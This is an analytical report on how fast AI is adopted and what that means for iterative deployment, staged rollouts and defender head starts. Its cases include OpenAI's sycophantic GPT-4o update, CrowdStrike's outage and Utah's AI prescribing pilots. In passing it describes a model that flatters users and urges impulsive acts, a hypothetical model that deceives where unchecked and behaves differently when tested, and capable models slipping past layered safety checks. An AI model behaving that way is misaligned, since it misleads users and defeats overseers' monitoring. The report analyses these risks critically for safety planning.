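There is also evidence that firms' own reports understate the effects. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) matched a Danish survey of firms' technology use to monthly payroll records. By late 2025, employment at firms that had first used AI in 2023 was 11% lower, relative to each firm's earlier trend, than at firms that had not adopted it. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people rather than laying anyone off. The gap was 25% in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7% in the others.

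The Danish firms adopted AI early and by choice, so they may have differed from other firms in ways the method does not account for. But the finding is easy to reconcile with the American surveys, in which 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, because a manager who leaves a vacancy unfilled may not think of it as an effect of AI. Unfilled vacancies matter more for safety plans than disappointing productivity figures do, because they are a step towards dependence on AI.

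### Where use is deep

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Software development is the clearest case of integration. About a fifth of all respondents, and 31% of those at large organisations, said they were scaling up agents that write software.

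These figures could be consistent with the AI Index Report 2026, even though agent use in that report was in single digits in almost every business function in 2025. An organisation that uses agents only in its IT department counts as a user overall but not in its other functions. Neither set of figures measures how much the agents are allowed to do without a person's approval, which people writing a safety plan would need to know.

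Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents also said that they had decided against buying a software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. A firm that does this must then maintain the program. If its staff cannot maintain the code without the agent that wrote it, the firm has become dependent on the agent without replacing anyone. Employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, according to the AI Index Report 2026. AI may not be the main cause, but fewer junior developers now means fewer experienced programmers later who could take the work back from agents.

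AI is widely used in finance and in professional services such as law, accounting and consulting, but how deeply is uncertain. In Allen's note, 63% of workers in finance and 62% in professional services used generative AI for work in late 2025. The Census Bureau's firm-level rate for finance and insurance was 33.9% in spring 2026, against 19.8% for all firms and 39.7% for the information sector, which includes software publishing and media. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the rate reached 50 to 60%. However, the most common generative AI tasks across the economy are writing, analysing documents and searching for information. A bank that used AI only for these tasks could keep operating without it, though more slowly for some weeks, while a bank that had handed its credit decisions to AI might be unable to lend. The surveys would count both banks in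 the same way.

In the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, only three points above the national rate, according to Kent Applied. Nursing and residential homes used it at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. Both a practice where one doctor dictates notes to an AI tool and a hospital that uses AI to sort its emergency patients count as users. The rate in retail was lower, at about 14% of businesses in the spring.

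The Census Bureau's and central banks' surveys of firms don't cover government departments or armed forces. This omission matters for safety because a state might hand consequential decisions to AI without this appearing in any commercial data.

### Which test speeds fit

The ten-year test speed is the closest match for firms in general, including health care, retail and most small businesses. At the recent pace, adoption alone would take eight or nine years to go from 10% to 90%, and most firms that have adopted AI have changed almost nothing about how they work. Finance and professional services might move faster, because so many of their employees already use AI and would need little persuasion to give it more work.

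Software development in large companies looks more like the two-year case. The share of large organisations scaling up agents rose by about half in one year, and programmers can start using a new model without waiting for regulatory approval or a new building. AI companies adopt their own models even faster.

A new model can reach individuals who already use a chatbot on the day the developer releases it, so a safety plan that needs time before the public encounters a fault has less time than the three-month case allows. A plan that only needs people to be able to stop using AI has much longer, because most users do not use it every day and would probably manage without it.

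None of the surveys shows an industry coming to depend on a model within three months of its first release. But they are poorly suited to detecting this, because they record whether a firm uses AI, not which model it uses. A firm that answered yes in both 2024 and 2026 may have replaced its model several times, and could have adopted the latest one almost immediately after its release. A count of adopters also would not reveal whether firms that buy from different vendors rely on the same underlying model, in which case a single fault would affect all of them.

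The best available evidence of dependence on AI is indirect. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in changing their operations were more likely to report that AI had reduced employment. After accounting for those two factors, it found no significant link between employees' use of AI for their own tasks and job cuts. This is a correlation, and only 2% of firms reported cuts, but it suggests that redesigned workflows are a better warning sign of dependence than the number of people using chatbots.

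Safety planners most need to know how long a firm could keep working if its AI stopped, and how many of its staff could still do the job. A firm could find out by turning the system off for a day, as the hospital does when its nurses sort patients by hand.

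## Iterative deployment: learning from each model before the next

Iterative deployment relies on a society that can manage without its AI, because developers may have to withdraw a faulty model while they learn from it. A firm can learn whether it could manage by turning its AI off for a day. OpenAI has defended iterative deployment in public statements since 2023. These statements assume, some more openly than others, that there will be time for it.

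### How OpenAI's case has changed

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued for a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. It hoped that deploying weaker versions first would minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. People and institutions would have time to understand what was happening, adapt the economy, put regulation in place and work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". This plan openly assumes a long adoption lag. But OpenAI also thought that AI might speed up its own development, and it expected the final stages of the transition to go quickly even if the start was slow. It said it would change its plans significantly if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted.

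OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives a different reason for the plan. The company had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden leap, which is why it at first held back GPT-2, an early language model. By 2025 it saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concluded that the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. It still listed time for society to adapt among the benefits, but its main argument is about the size of the steps between models and doesn't specify how long each step should last. Ten small steps in ten weeks would be gradual in this sense, but would leave almost no time to learn from each model.

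*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, a single-author essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a similar criticism. Forecasters call progress "continuous" when it follows the existing trend, even if that trend is very steep. OpenAI expected the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s. The essay describes this as centuries of change within a few years, which slightly overstates OpenAI's claim, since OpenAI said only that the transformation would start within a few years. Still, it is hard to see why being predictable would make the change manageable.

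In *AI progress and recommendations*, from November 2025, OpenAI described two schools of thought about AI and gave different advice for each. For AI as a "normal technology", its priorities included promoting innovation and protecting the privacy of conversations with AI. OpenAI placed AI of roughly 2025's level in this category, so it wanted that AI to "diffuse everywhere" with little additional regulation. If superintelligence spreads too fast for typical regulation to do much, OpenAI proposed that developers work closely with the executive branches and safety institutes of several countries, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

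Its doubt about regulation is a large concession, because one of the reasons given for gradual deployment in 2023 was that it would allow time to put regulation in place. OpenAI also didn't explain how to tell when AI had moved from the first category to the second. A developer that learns by releasing models would need to know this before each release.

In *Our principles*, Altman wrote that co-evolution "requires time" and that society must contend with each level of AI capability, understand it, integrate it and work out the best way forward. Integration is therefore part of the learning. This creates a problem for the plan, because the more thoroughly people build a model into their work, the harder the model becomes to withdraw.

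Six weeks later, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, predicted that within a few years AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress. They called for an international organisation that could help coordinate a slowdown when needed, so that safety, alignment and society's resilience "can keep pace". OpenAI had at first expected a gradual transition to allow time for this, but by June 2026 its leaders thought that companies and governments might have to make time by slowing development.

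### Four premises

The argument for iterative deployment needs four things to be true:

1. What developers learn from one model applies to the next.
2. Faults show while the stakes are low.
3. Developers and users absorb the lessons before the next model arrives or people come to rely on the present one.
4. A release can be undone.

Whether lessons from one model carry over to the next depends on how similar the models are, not on how slowly society adopts AI. Even if adoption took thirty years, the newest model could fail in unfamiliar ways. OpenAI accepted part of this in 2025, when it described insights from earlier models and training methods as "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

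A fault does less harm when adoption is slow, because fewer people are handing important decisions to the model. But some faults appear only once a model has enough ability, or enough authority, to do something seriously wrong. Slow adoption may just delay the discovery of those faults.

Absorbing the lessons has two deadlines. If R is the response time, I the interval until the next release and L the adoption lag, the plan needs

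R < min(I, L)

Developers decide when to release models, so the next one can come out within weeks even if adoption takes ten years. Discovering a fault after the next release matters less if lessons carry over well, because they can still improve later models. Discovering it after the model has been widely adopted is worse, because people by then depend on the faulty model.

Undoing a release depends most of all on the lag between release and wide adoption. Withdrawing a model that runs on the developer's own servers is technically simple, but the people who use it make withdrawal difficult. Open-weight models are the exception, because the developer cannot recall them at any stage.

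### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI has tried both to undo an update to GPT-4o within days and to retire the model after people had used it for more than a year. It had offered GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes AI sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

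OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a timeline of the update and its rollback. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours, so the whole episode lasted about five days. The account's opening suggests three days because it dates the update to 25 April, when the rollout ended, and the rollback to 28 April, when the rollback began.

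The number of people affected is less certain. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. That is roughly an upper limit on how many used the faulty version, which was fully live for only a few days.

This rollback is close to the best evidence we could have that a developer can undo a release. The old version still existed, it ran on OpenAI's servers, and few people had had time to rely on the new one. OpenAI didn't need to understand the fault before removing it. On 2 May, after the rollback was finished, it still had only an early assessment of the cause. During training, OpenAI rates a model's answers and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. For this update, it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believed that the update's changes had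 together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

The case gives less reason to expect that faults will show while the stakes are low. OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but none of the company's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive results and launched it. It later acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. So the stakes can rise between releases, as people begin to trust a product they already have with new things.

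The fault was also unusually easy to spot because it appeared all at once and users could recognise flattery. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If each had made the model slightly more flattering, a weekend of monitoring might not have detected the change.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. But returning to the old version may not have removed the milder form of the problem. The following February, The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) still described GPT-4o's style as people-pleasing.

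### Why GPT-4o was hard to retire

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Paying customers objected, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers wanted more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. People had about 15 months to get used to GPT-4o before this removal, compared with a few days for the April update.

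OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o succeeded. It announced the retirement on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but this figure understates how attached people were. Only paying subscribers could use ChatGPT's model selector, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), so the many people on the free version could not have chosen GPT-4o. Even 0.1% of, say, 100 million daily users is 100,000 people. Some users were so unwilling to lose the model that they were building their own versions of it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, 2026). OpenAI also kept GPT-4o available through its API, the interface other companies' software uses to call its models, so products built on GPT-4o could carry on as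 before.

Neither attempt is much evidence of what would happen in an emergency. OpenAI was replacing a product, and it would probably have resisted complaints for longer if it had believed that GPT-4o was dangerous. Most of these subscribers weren't strictly dependent on GPT-4o either, since they could use GPT-5. But they got the withdrawal reversed in a day, even though they stood to lose only a favourite conversational style and some familiar ways of working. A hospital that had replaced its triage nurses with a model would have a much stronger case for keeping that model available.

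The dispute also gives a rough idea of how long a developer takes to apply a lesson. OpenAI wrote that users' feedback about GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but it did not consider the improvements sufficient to retire GPT-4o until late January, more than five months after it first tried. This lesson was easy to learn because users had told the company exactly what they missed.

### Four models in seven weeks

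The five months that OpenAI took to satisfy GPT-4o's users is a long time compared with the gaps between releases in late 2026. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The three gaps between those releases averaged two to two and a half weeks. At that pace, Google would release nine or ten models in five months.

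Google also released four versions of its smaller Gemini Flash model between May and early September, Fortune (2026) reported, with the fourth coming three weeks after the third. The third had come three weeks after the second, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026). Google repeatedly delayed its flagship Pro model over the same period, so a short average gap between releases doesn't mean that every kind of model arrives on time.

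Counting releases also exaggerates how much there is to learn from each. Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index of overall ability, one point more than Gemini 4 Carbon, an earlier model in the series. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, presented lower cost as one of Neon's main attractions. If successive models are this similar, most lessons from one should still hold for the next, and a developer that needs five months to act on them loses little from the delay.

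But models with similar scores can still behave differently. OpenAI had expected the April 2025 update to be so subtle that it did not announce it in advance, and the model kept the same name. Changing the settings of a single model can also have unexpected effects. On one of Artificial Analysis's tests, Neon scored 33.4% at its second-highest level of effort and 28.0% at the highest. A user who had learned to choose the highest setting for difficult work would have got worse results on that test.

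A developer can also choose to wait. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI was slowing work on Astra, an unreleased model, until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one form of training for its latest models. The company kept a larger training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

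OpenAI lost time and money through these delays, which makes them better evidence of caution than a promise to be careful. But they lasted only weeks, and one company's pause gives the public little extra time to adjust while its competitors continue. Google released a Flash model that same August and another on 2 September. OpenAI was soon moving quickly again too. It was still preparing Astra for release on 1 September, and by 17 November it had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

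### What release may fail to teach

More time between models would not help if the next one failed in a way the last one showed no sign of. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for current models, with suitable precautions. But he expects "phase changes", points at which safety measures stop working or no longer match the threat. He thinks this could easily happen just as failures become far more dangerous, because greater capability may cause both.

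Mowshowitz adds that AI is improving exponentially, so a developer that waits for observable harm will respond too late. For example, if a dangerous ability doubled every four months and the response took a year, new models would by then have eight times as much of that ability as the model that prompted the response. He therefore thinks iterative deployment can be great "if and only if" developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

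OpenAI came close to accepting this in November 2025, when it wrote that studying AI systems could help decide whether the whole field should slow down. But people disagree about what counts as a reason to stop. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the 2025 safety statement inclined the company to release models unless it had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A developer applying such a standard would usually have a reason to stop only after the harm had begun.

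Releases may also speed up AI development, leaving developers less time to learn from each model. Mowshowitz describes ChatGPT's launch as a starting gun that greatly increased interest in AI and spending on it. He also worries that if some companies release models as soon as the models are ready, others may do the same. It is hard to say how much of the acceleration would have happened anyway.

Some researchers worry instead that developers will learn to remove misbehaviour without removing its cause. If a model deceives its users, the developer can train it on the cases people noticed until it stops. The model may still deceive people in cases nobody checks, especially if it can tell when it is being tested. Reports of deception would then fall towards zero, which would look like progress.

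OpenAI looked for the cause of the flattering update in its training signals and restored a version without the change, so the episode is not a clear example of a developer merely suppressing a symptom. But short release intervals make that worry more serious. Suppressing a symptom usually takes less time than finding its cause, and a team with two weeks until the next launch has an obvious reason to choose the quicker option.

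Altman replies that OpenAI does not mean iterative deployment "as our only safety strategy" and must also build safe systems and work on technical alignment, which means making AI behave as people intend. He expects periods when developers and governments will have to solve serious problems together before going further. The 2025 statement describes several layers of protection, including safety training, tests and monitoring, all of which would have to fail for an accident to happen. It also allows for releasing a risky model only to trusted users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) repeats the case for combining tests with monitoring and rollback, after limited internal use of a model revealed faults that the tests had missed.

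This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks OpenAI plans to rely on trial and error alone. How much the layers help depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each of four layers misses a fault one time in ten. If their failures are unrelated, all four miss it one time in 10,000, but if they always fail together, they miss it one time in ten. Mowshowitz expects something closer to the second case for very capable models, because the skills that get a model past one layer would mostly get it past the others. He would count the extra layers as perhaps one more chance at most.

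The MIRI essay makes a more basic objection to the approach, arguing that a company that thinks its product could cause human extinction should have to show, before building it, that it won't. This objection doesn't depend on how fast people adopt the product, because nobody could roll back a release that ended in extinction. It has much less force for faults like flattery, which OpenAI's tests missed and users exposed within days.

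### The plan at three test speeds

If people take ten years to become dependent on AI, the release schedule is the main constraint on learning from each model before the next. The hospital with the faulty triage tool can go back to sorting patients by hand during the twelve-month repair. But a vendor that released a model every three weeks would release about 17 in that time, and the repair would have to work on a model that did not exist when the fault appeared. Slow adoption keeps patients safer during the repair, but it can't ensure that what was learned from the old model applies to the new one.

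If adoption takes two years, how easily a developer can withdraw a faulty model depends on the kind of fault. It can still withdraw an update within days if the problem appears abruptly, as it did with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. If the repair takes a year, withdrawing the model becomes steadily harder while customers wait. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o 15 months after its release, subscribers forced it to reverse the decision, though far less was at stake.

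Keeping old models available would help, because customers could go back to them. But OpenAI retires models quickly in ChatGPT. GPT-5 lasted about six months there, and GPT-5.1 was retired on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, although businesses could still use it through the API. A developer that stores a retired model can bring it back, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in August 2025, but the old model may be of little use to a customer that has rebuilt its work around the newer one.

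If people come to depend on a model in only three months, a developer still has ample time for a five-day response like the one in April 2025. It can undo a bad update as long as the fault is obvious and the previous version can still do the work. Slower kinds of learning would take too long. OpenAI needed more than five months to satisfy the people who missed GPT-4o, and the institutional changes it hoped for in 2023, such as new regulation and an adapted economy, would take far longer. Developers would therefore have to find most serious faults before release and be willing to delay the release when they found them.

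## Staged rollouts: trying a system on a few people first

A staged rollout lets a developer find faults while only a small group is using the system. The developer decides in advance what result would halt the rollout, and widens access only if that result does not appear.

Software engineers call the first group a canary, after the birds miners used to detect gas. The security company CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a typical version, in which an update that does well on the canary machines goes to a series of larger groups, called rings. After each step, engineers wait for problems to surface, study the data from the machines, and then either continue or roll back. Microsoft suggests that customers put their less valuable machines in the early rings.

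Drug regulators expect a similar but much slower process. The slower pace makes sense because liver damage from a drug may not be obvious for months, whereas a computer crash is obvious within minutes. Companies usually test a new drug on a few dozen people, then on a few hundred patients, then on a larger group that may include thousands. An independent committee often watches the results of a large trial and can recommend stopping it if too many patients are harmed. Regulators still monitor the drug after approval, because a trial can easily miss a rare side effect.

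### GPT-2 in four sizes

The best-known staged release of an AI model is that of GPT-2, which OpenAI released over nine months in 2019. When OpenAI announced the model in February, it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, the company feared that people would use larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, then versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion. It published the last two partly because it had found "minimal evidence of misuse".

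*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes staged rollouts as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Preparing for misuse is closer to giving defenders a head start, as with the later restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

GPT-2's stages also differed from an engineer's rings because anyone could download each version. OpenAI controlled how capable the public model was, but not how many people used it. It could hold back the next size, but could not recall a model it had already released. The lack of misuse was also weaker evidence than in a normal pilot, since people may have ignored the small model because it wrote badly.

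OpenAI now regards the decision to withhold GPT-2 as "outsized caution", according to The Decoder's coverage of the company's 2025 safety statement. Miles Brundage disputes this, arguing that the gradual release already followed the philosophy of iterative deployment and that many safety experts welcomed it given what people knew at the time. Brundage's argument is stronger, because the low level of misuse doesn't show that OpenAI could have known in February 2019 that misuse would be low. It knew this by November partly because it had released the smaller models first.

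### What a clean pilot proves

Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a pilot runs for n uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 uses without a failure the bound is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the pilot alone can't show that.

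A pilot can miss a rare fault that will occur often once the system has many users. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations has about a 10% chance (1 − e^(−0.1)) of appearing in a pilot of 100,000 conversations. If people then have a billion conversations a day with the system, the fault will occur about 1,000 times a day. A pilot would need about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one example.

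The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to about 6/n. If they are looking for the wrong thing, they learn nothing from the bound, as with the flattering GPT-4o update, which its small group of trial users seemed to like.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026, a company called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages:

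- For the first 100 patients, over at least four weeks, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it.
- In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients and lasts at least eight weeks, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
- In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a doctor.

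To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Accounts of the stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions one physician in the first stage and more frequent reviews in the others. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, describes the second stage as the "next" 500 or so patients, which would make about 600 in all.

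If physicians have checked 500 patients and found no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or one patient in 167. A system that seriously harms one patient in 500 would have a 37% chance of seriously harming none of the first 500. If it then treated 100,000 people, it would seriously harm about 200 of them.

The agreement target is even looser. If physicians agree with the AI in exactly 95 of the first 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could be about 10%. Some disagreements are harmless, since two dermatologists may reasonably prefer different creams. Fadul also told KSL that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and the company reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. These results make it unlikely that the system is outright incompetent, but they are weaker evidence about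 rare mistakes, which could all be among the remaining 4%.

The third stage could catch many mistakes that patients notice, because physicians review every reported side effect. A mistake the patient doesn't notice, such as treating a skin cancer as a pimple, has only a one in ten chance of being in the monthly sample.

### What the restricted list adds

Limits on what the AI may prescribe contribute far more to the pilot's safety. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, the system can choose only from pre-approved treatment pathways. It offers no oral drugs and does not cover severe acne. The wrong cream will usually do less harm than a wrong choice from all the drugs a dermatologist could prescribe, so a 0.6% failure rate is much easier to accept.

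The list also gives the state information that the rule of three leaves out. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that prior knowledge is especially valuable when a trial has recorded no failures. In the simplest version of its approach, if earlier experience is worth as much as m clean cases, the bound after n clean cases in the trial is about 3/(m + n). Doctors have prescribed acne creams for decades. If that experience were worth 5,000 clean cases, another 500 would bring the bound down to about 0.05%. But the experience is with the creams, and is little evidence of whether an AI gives the right one to the right patient.

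Another pilot in Utah covers many more drugs. Since early 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, for conditions such as diabetes and depression. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If all 1,250 cases were clean, the bound for the system overall would be 0.24%, lower than in the acne pilot. But with one renewal each, that is an average of six or seven patients per drug, fewer than a shorter list would give, so a mistake specific to one drug could easily go unseen.

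### Harms that a larger pilot can't find

Trying a system on more people helps reveal faults that occur at random and show quickly. If the acne system gives one patient in 5,000 a cream that burns their skin, the fault will probably not appear among 500 patients but almost certainly will among 15,000.

Other harms take time to appear. The Doctronic system renews prescriptions without changing them, so a patient might stay for years on a drug that a doctor would have replaced at a check-up. Nolla hopes to free dermatologists from routine acne so that they can concentrate on serious cases, but if trainees learn by treating routine acne, dermatologists could be less skilled a decade later. A pilot that ends before a harm appears cannot detect it, however many patients it includes. Following 10,000 patients for a month or 100 patients for 100 months produces 10,000 patient-months of data, but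 only the second could reveal a harm that takes five years to appear. If the delay varies, a larger pilot helps a little, because a few people may suffer the harm early.

Some harms appear only when many systems interact or nearly everyone relies on the same one. Suppose an AI prescriber favoured one antibiotic cream. Prescribing it to 500 patients would barely affect the bacteria in circulation, and a reviewing doctor might find nothing wrong with any single prescription, but prescribing it to 50 million could spread resistance to the antibiotic. Similarly, if the triage tool fails in one hospital, ambulances can go to the next, but if every hospital in the city uses the tool, they all fail together. A trial in one hospital wouldn't show what happens then, and testing it would require the whole city to use the tool, which a pilot is meant to avoid.

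### What CrowdStrike's missing stage cost

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent an update to its security software on customers' Windows computers, and the computers began to crash. The company withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then it had affected about 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) attributes the broad damage to the number of critical services that used CrowdStrike.

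CrowdStrike withdrew the update after just over an hour, but this did not fix the machines that had already crashed. It took ten days, until 29 July, for about 99% of its Windows installations to be back online.

CrowdStrike did stage its main software releases. Its own employees used a new version first, then early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But this update was "Rapid Response Content", a file of instructions for spotting new kinds of attack, and the company sent such files to everyone at once so that customers could respond quickly. AI developers could easily leave the same gap if they stage each new model carefully but change its standing instructions for all users at once.

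CrowdStrike's definition of the file listed 21 inputs, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Tests and four earlier updates had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never tried to read it. The July update required a specific value, so the software read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

A staged release would have worked very well here, because the fault was obvious and appeared almost immediately. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But the four earlier updates provided no evidence about this fault, however many machines had run them, because a clean record is evidence only about the conditions that came up. Similarly, Fadul hopes to extend the acne system to patients as young as 13 and sees promise in treating urinary tract infections,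 but results from 500 adults with mild acne would provide little evidence about either.

CrowdStrike has since added canary tests and rings for these files.

### What competition does to the stages

The longer a company spends on a pilot, the more time its rivals have to win customers. A company that thinks its competitors will skip a stage has a reason to skip it too, even if all of them would prefer to be careful.

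Competition probably reduces the length of pilots more than their size. A chatbot company with 100 million daily users can give an update to 1% of them and have a million conversations within a day. If it could reliably check them all and found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be three in a million. It could then launch with impressive statistics but no information about problems that take a month to appear. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. Google's recent Gemini models came out two to two and a half weeks apart. At that pace, Google would release about five models in the 12 weeks that Utah's first two stages require.

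A stage can also end before the developer decides to end it. Stability AI at first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service. It planned to publish the model's weights (its trained parameters) later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

Rules that bind all competitors remove much of the advantage of skipping a stage. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires the security companies in its partner programme to update Windows machines gradually, in monitored rings. Liability also discourages skipping stages. Utah's contract for the acne pilot, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm that the AI's output causes. About three months in, a doctor still had to authorise every Doctronic renewal, even though nobody had reported a serious incident, according to the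 state's update in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had meanwhile found possible weaknesses that a malicious user could exploit. This pace is slow by AI companies' standards, but the state wanted more time before drawing conclusions.

### How much of a pilot fits into the lag

If ten years pass between a system's release and people's dependence on it, a one-year pilot like Utah's takes up a tenth of that time. Planners could run it for three years instead and look for harms that develop slowly. Gradual adoption would also act as an unplanned staged rollout for problems that arise when many hospitals rely on the same tool. People could see what happened as the share of hospitals using it rose from 5% to 10% and then 20%, provided that somebody was watching and the vendor left the tool more or less unchanged.

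If the lag is two years, a one-year pilot still leaves a year to act on the results. Such a pilot can find side effects that take months to appear, but the trainee dermatologists' lost practice would show up long after hospitals came to depend on the system.

If the adoption lag were three months, Utah's first two stages would take up nearly all of it. Canary releases that last hours or days would still fit, and are well worth doing to catch crashes and other abrupt faults. A longer pilot is possible only if someone can make everyone else wait. Utah can do this because practising medicine normally requires a licence, and the state has relaxed its rules only for the activities in the pilot. The pilot then lengthens the adoption lag, because people who can't yet use the system can't come to depend on it. A chatbot developer has to delay its own wider release while its rivals carry on, and it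 can't make anyone wait for a model once it has published the weights.

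## Head starts for defenders: restricting access while others prepare

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can choose who uses it first. In a staged rollout, the first users help the developer find faults in the model. Under a head-start plan, those users apply the model's dangerous capability to find and fix weaknesses in other systems. The developer releases the model more widely once they have had time to prepare.

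The plan works only if defenders finish before another developer matches the capability and releases it without restrictions. If they are patching software and the head start lasts H days, they need

H > V + kP + U

Here V is the time it takes to check a flaw and report it to the software's maintainers. The maintainers fix k such flaws one after another, each fix takes P days, and users then take U days to install the last fix.

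The developer that holds the model back controls very little of this, because H depends mainly on its rivals, P on the maintainers and U on the users. The plan needs the dangerous capability to spread slowly and security fixes to spread fast. Slow adoption gives most safety plans more time, but slow adoption of security fixes is a danger. A hospital that puts off an update because it can't take its patient records offline stays exposed, and the published fix may have revealed the flaw to attackers.

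### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, is the best-documented plan of this kind. The company did not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to secure their own code and open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

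The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the line of code containing the FFmpeg flaw five million times.

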